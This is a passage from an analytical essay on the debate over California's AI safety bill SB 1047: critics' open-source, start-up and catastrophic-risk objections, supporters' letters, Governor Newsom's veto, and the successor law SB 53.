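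So the Alliance was probably wrong to expect that progress would soon bring open models under the bill. Open models could have advanced far beyond their 2024 level while staying outside it, which eases the worry about a freeze but raises doubts about the bill's power to prevent catastrophes. The state could have lowered the computing threshold, but that would not have solved this problem, since many open models may cost less to train than the bill's $100 million minimum.

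The Alliance's worry is more convincing when it is about how dangerous a model is rather than how large. If a covered model could materially help someone build a biological weapon, and its safeguards would not survive fine-tuning, the developer of a closed model could try to manage the risk by controlling access. An open-weight developer could not, and probably could not have published the model lawfully. The bill would then have limited the capabilities of large open models at the point where they became dangerous, rather than at their 2024 level. Wiener and the sponsors presumably intended this.

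## How did other critics argue, and did open source decide the veto?

Many critics besides the AI Alliance opposed SB 1047, often for different reasons, and some had little interest in open models. Most of the best-known objections predate Wiener's amendments of 15 August, which removed several of the provisions critics had complained about.

### Open-source groups that wanted changes

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were among the mildest critics. In their letter of 8 August, they supported the bill's aims and praised the plan for a public computing cluster, but asked Wiener to reconsider four points. They wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and a broader definition of open source, since many developers publish their weights with some restrictions on use. They thought developers could not responsibly specify in advance which tests would show that a model and all its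 derivatives were safe. They also wanted the bill to require the regulator to relax the computing threshold as models proved harmless.

The three organisations did not mention the shutdown rule. They know as much as anyone about how people share open models, so they presumably thought the Assembly had dealt with it in June.

Wiener's amendments a week later met much of their request, on both the standard of care and the advance tests. After the bill passed, Mozilla acknowledged "positive changes" but still asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives". Its one specific example was that the new board would oversee the thresholds but have no legal duty to update them as AI proved safe. That seems a weak reason to reject the whole bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, even the June text required the regulator to revise the definition of a covered model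 every year and aim it at the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

All three had a stake in the outcome. Mozilla and EleutherAI build open software and models, and Hugging Face sells services to people who use the models it hosts. None of them was likely to train a covered model, so their stake, like the Linux Foundation's, was in what larger companies would keep giving away.

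### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard, two computer scientists known for their online AI courses, rejected the bill's whole approach. Ng, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, called it a fundamental mistake to regulate AI technology rather than its applications. Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a word processor or a calculator, whose maker cannot prevent all misuse. He wanted rules for high-risk uses in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Their argument is close to what Zemlin told the Geneva panel about putting the burden downstream, and it goes further than the AI Alliance's complaint in May, which was mainly about the shutdown rule.

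The best example for this view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, quoted it to the Senate (EFF, 2024). A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't given, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

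The example works less well for the harms in SB 1047. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are more dangerous in themselves than an email about an unpaid invoice, and a developer can test whether its model provides such instructions. Rules on use also work best on people who intend to obey them, such as hospitals subject to a law on medical AI. They are less likely to deter someone planning a mass poisoning, who is already breaking much more serious laws.

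Ng also had practical complaints, some of them good. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, when even leading researchers disagreed about what harms a model might cause. The regulator could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until small teams needed an auditor. That was a fair reading of the June text, at least for teams that fine-tuned a covered model. The August amendments dealt with both complaints by removing the perjury penalty and adding the $10 million minimum. They did not address Ng's fear that a jury might decide years later that a developer's precautions had been unreasonable, and juries do judge "reasonable care" in hindsight.

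Howard seems to have been writing about the spring version of the bill. He called the definition of a covered model extremely broad, which was more plausible under that version's looser size test.

Both men had business interests in AI. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI start-ups, and Howard is chief executive of Answer.AI, a research company, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

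### The cost to start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a 14-page letter on 2 August, arguing mainly that the bill would burden start-ups. The firm managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers.

Its figures do not support this very well. The firm wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised more than that. But the bill measured spending on the computing for a single model, not money raised. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the three models it named (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) were all below the 10^26 operations required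 for a new model to be covered. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill's definition of a developer left out people who fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

The firm's argument about the shutdown rule was stronger. Wiener had told the firm that the rule covered only models within the developer's control. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, pointed out the gap in the June wording that the final text later closed.

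Ramaswamy had an unusual worry about the bill's advisory committee, which would have written guidelines for open-source developers and suggested incentives such as tax credits. He argued that since every covered model would already have to meet the bill's basic duties, guidelines could only add to the burden on open developers. Other parts of the letter, such as the argument that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states, had nothing to do with open models.

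Trade associations made much the same economic case. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto, partly on the grounds that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". That claim was wrong by then, because the bill's main safety duties required only reasonable care. The AI Alliance also predicted, in a statement that Chamber of Progress reproduced, that the bill would slow innovation and undermine California's economic growth. The trade associations spoke for businesses that make, sell or use AI, and some had members that the bill would have regulated directly.

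### Doubts about catastrophic risk

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised the open-source objection and also questioned the bill's priorities. Both complained that it ignored deepfakes and biased systems, which Zemlin had also put ahead of more speculative dangers.

Li (2024), in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, wrote that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the rule did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* counts what opponents said about the kill switch's scope among their four most significant false claims. Marcus and Brookings had the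 better reading of the bill, and the Assembly committee had explained the point seven weeks before Li's article.

Li was more convincing about universities. She accepted that academic models fell below the threshold, but students and researchers depend on open-weight models that companies publish. Lofgren explained how they might lose access to those models. In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that original developers would stop releasing models if they were liable for what others did with them. This prediction about incentives did not depend on misreading the shutdown rule, although Lofgren repeated that mistake too. She also cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended monitoring open weights but not restricting them for the time being.

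Lofgren differed from the AI Alliance on the evidence. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and argued that there were no standard tests yet for whether a model could. This was a serious problem for a bill that relied on testing. But without good tests a developer can't show that a model is safe either, and the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about models larger than any that existed then.

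Li had a commercial interest that her article did not disclose. She had founded World Labs, a start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's veto, Big Tech beats democracy* that Andreessen Horowitz was one of the start-up's backers. Lofgren had no product to sell, but she represented part of Silicon Valley and wrote at length about its economy.

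### Leaving it to Washington

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August because it wanted federal rules for frontier models. It argued that state agencies lacked expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. It mentioned open source only to say that the balance between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. OpenAI sold access to closed models and would probably have had to comply with the bill, but it did not argue for either open or closed models, unlike the AI Alliance, which wanted to protect open ones.

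Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to the role of the Attorney General and the new board. But OpenAI had no answer to the possibility that Congress would do nothing.

### The case for the bill

In a letter to Newsom the same day, Anthropic (2024) said it doubted Congress would act in time. It had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and thought the new text was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. The company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and thought the bill's supporters had been slow to take its side effects seriously.

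Anthropic listed as a benefit that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable downstream harm, which open-source critics objected to. They disagreed partly because of how the companies work, since Anthropic keeps its weights private and can cut off a customer who misuses its model. Anthropic also already had the kind of safety policy the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one.

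Four professors made a less hesitant case for the bill on 7 August. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Developers would not need a licence, would assess their own risks and would not face strict liability (liability without fault) after a catastrophe. The professors thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and they cited aircraft and medicines as technologies that industry and government had deliberately made safe.

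The professors also thought it absurd that large companies would leave a market the size of California. In her letter of the same date, however, Lofgren pointed out that Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. The professors did not discuss open models, although one of them, Lawrence Lessig, founded Creative Commons, which writes public licences for sharing creative work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener responded to the open-source critics by citing the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and the fact that key requirements applied only to models the developer controlled.

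The EFF was not a supporter, although the Assembly committee still listed its position as "support if amended" in June. The EFF had written in March that it could not support the bill as it stood, and it wanted Wiener to concentrate on the public computing cluster. It also objected to criminal penalties for developers who predicted the future wrongly, and argued that developers cannot control what people do with a model after release.

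### What Newsom said

Newsom discussed the bill on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. Crowley (2024), in *Will Silicon Valley's AI future shift?*, reported that Newsom feared a "chilling effect" on the open-source community. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) described the same worry as one about AI development in general. Newsom also talked about keeping California's lead, saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He also felt a responsibility to address some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

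Twelve days later, Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wrote that any such law should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI is heading.

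He did not mention open source, open weights, the shutdown rule or developers' liability.

Newsom's reasons match some critics' arguments much better than others. His passage on high-risk settings is close to Ng's and Howard's arguments. But he expressly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument by writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His point about small models would be an odd one for a supporter of open source to make, because most open-weight models were far below the bill's threshold. A law that followed his reasoning and covered small but dangerous models could have burdened open developers more than SB 1047 did.

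Campaigners on each side gave simpler accounts of the veto in terms of their own cause, and neither account is good evidence of why Newsom acted. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng wrote "We won!" and thanked many people, including Li, the investors Martin Casado and Marc Andreessen, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue and Meta's Yann LeCun. He did not name Zemlin or the Linux Foundation. He quoted Newsom on the need for evidence but nothing from him about open source. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

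The open-source objection may have influenced Newsom indirectly, through members of his own party. Lovely considers national Democrats the industry's most powerful allies, and notes that a letter from members of Congress and a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, both cited Li's article prominently. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress had written to Newsom by 15 August, and OpenAI remarked that they rarely encouraged a veto. If the objection did reach him this way, a mistaken claim about the kill switch may have contributed to the veto. But these politicians also argued about jobs, evidence and California's economy, and Newsom himself brought up the economy more than anything else. He had enough reasons to veto the bill without the open-source objection, though it probably made the decision easier.

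### What California did next

Newsom convened an expert group to study frontier models and suggest workable safeguards. Scott Wiener's office names the group's leaders as Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li, one of the bill's most prominent critics, therefore helped to shape its replacement. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, and Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

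SB 53 is mostly about transparency. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who warn of such risks. It has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But a large developer must follow its own published framework, so it could break the law by releasing a dangerous model if it had promised in that framework not to. SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care over copies that strangers have fine-tuned.

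The law still singles out models by size, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, although its heaviest duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed it, probably because the size test had bothered him less than what SB 1047 demanded of the companies above it, though the expert group may have changed his mind instead. In September 2026 he signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent audits of AI systems. SB 1047 would have made such audits compulsory for covered models.

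Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, raised a problem similar to the one with the original shutdown rule. The act, which took effect in August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output and to revoke the licence of anyone they know has disabled the marking. Open-source licences generally do not allow revocation while the user keeps to their terms, and revoking a licence would not delete copies users already have. Open-source groups sought amendments in 2026, but the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, dissented.
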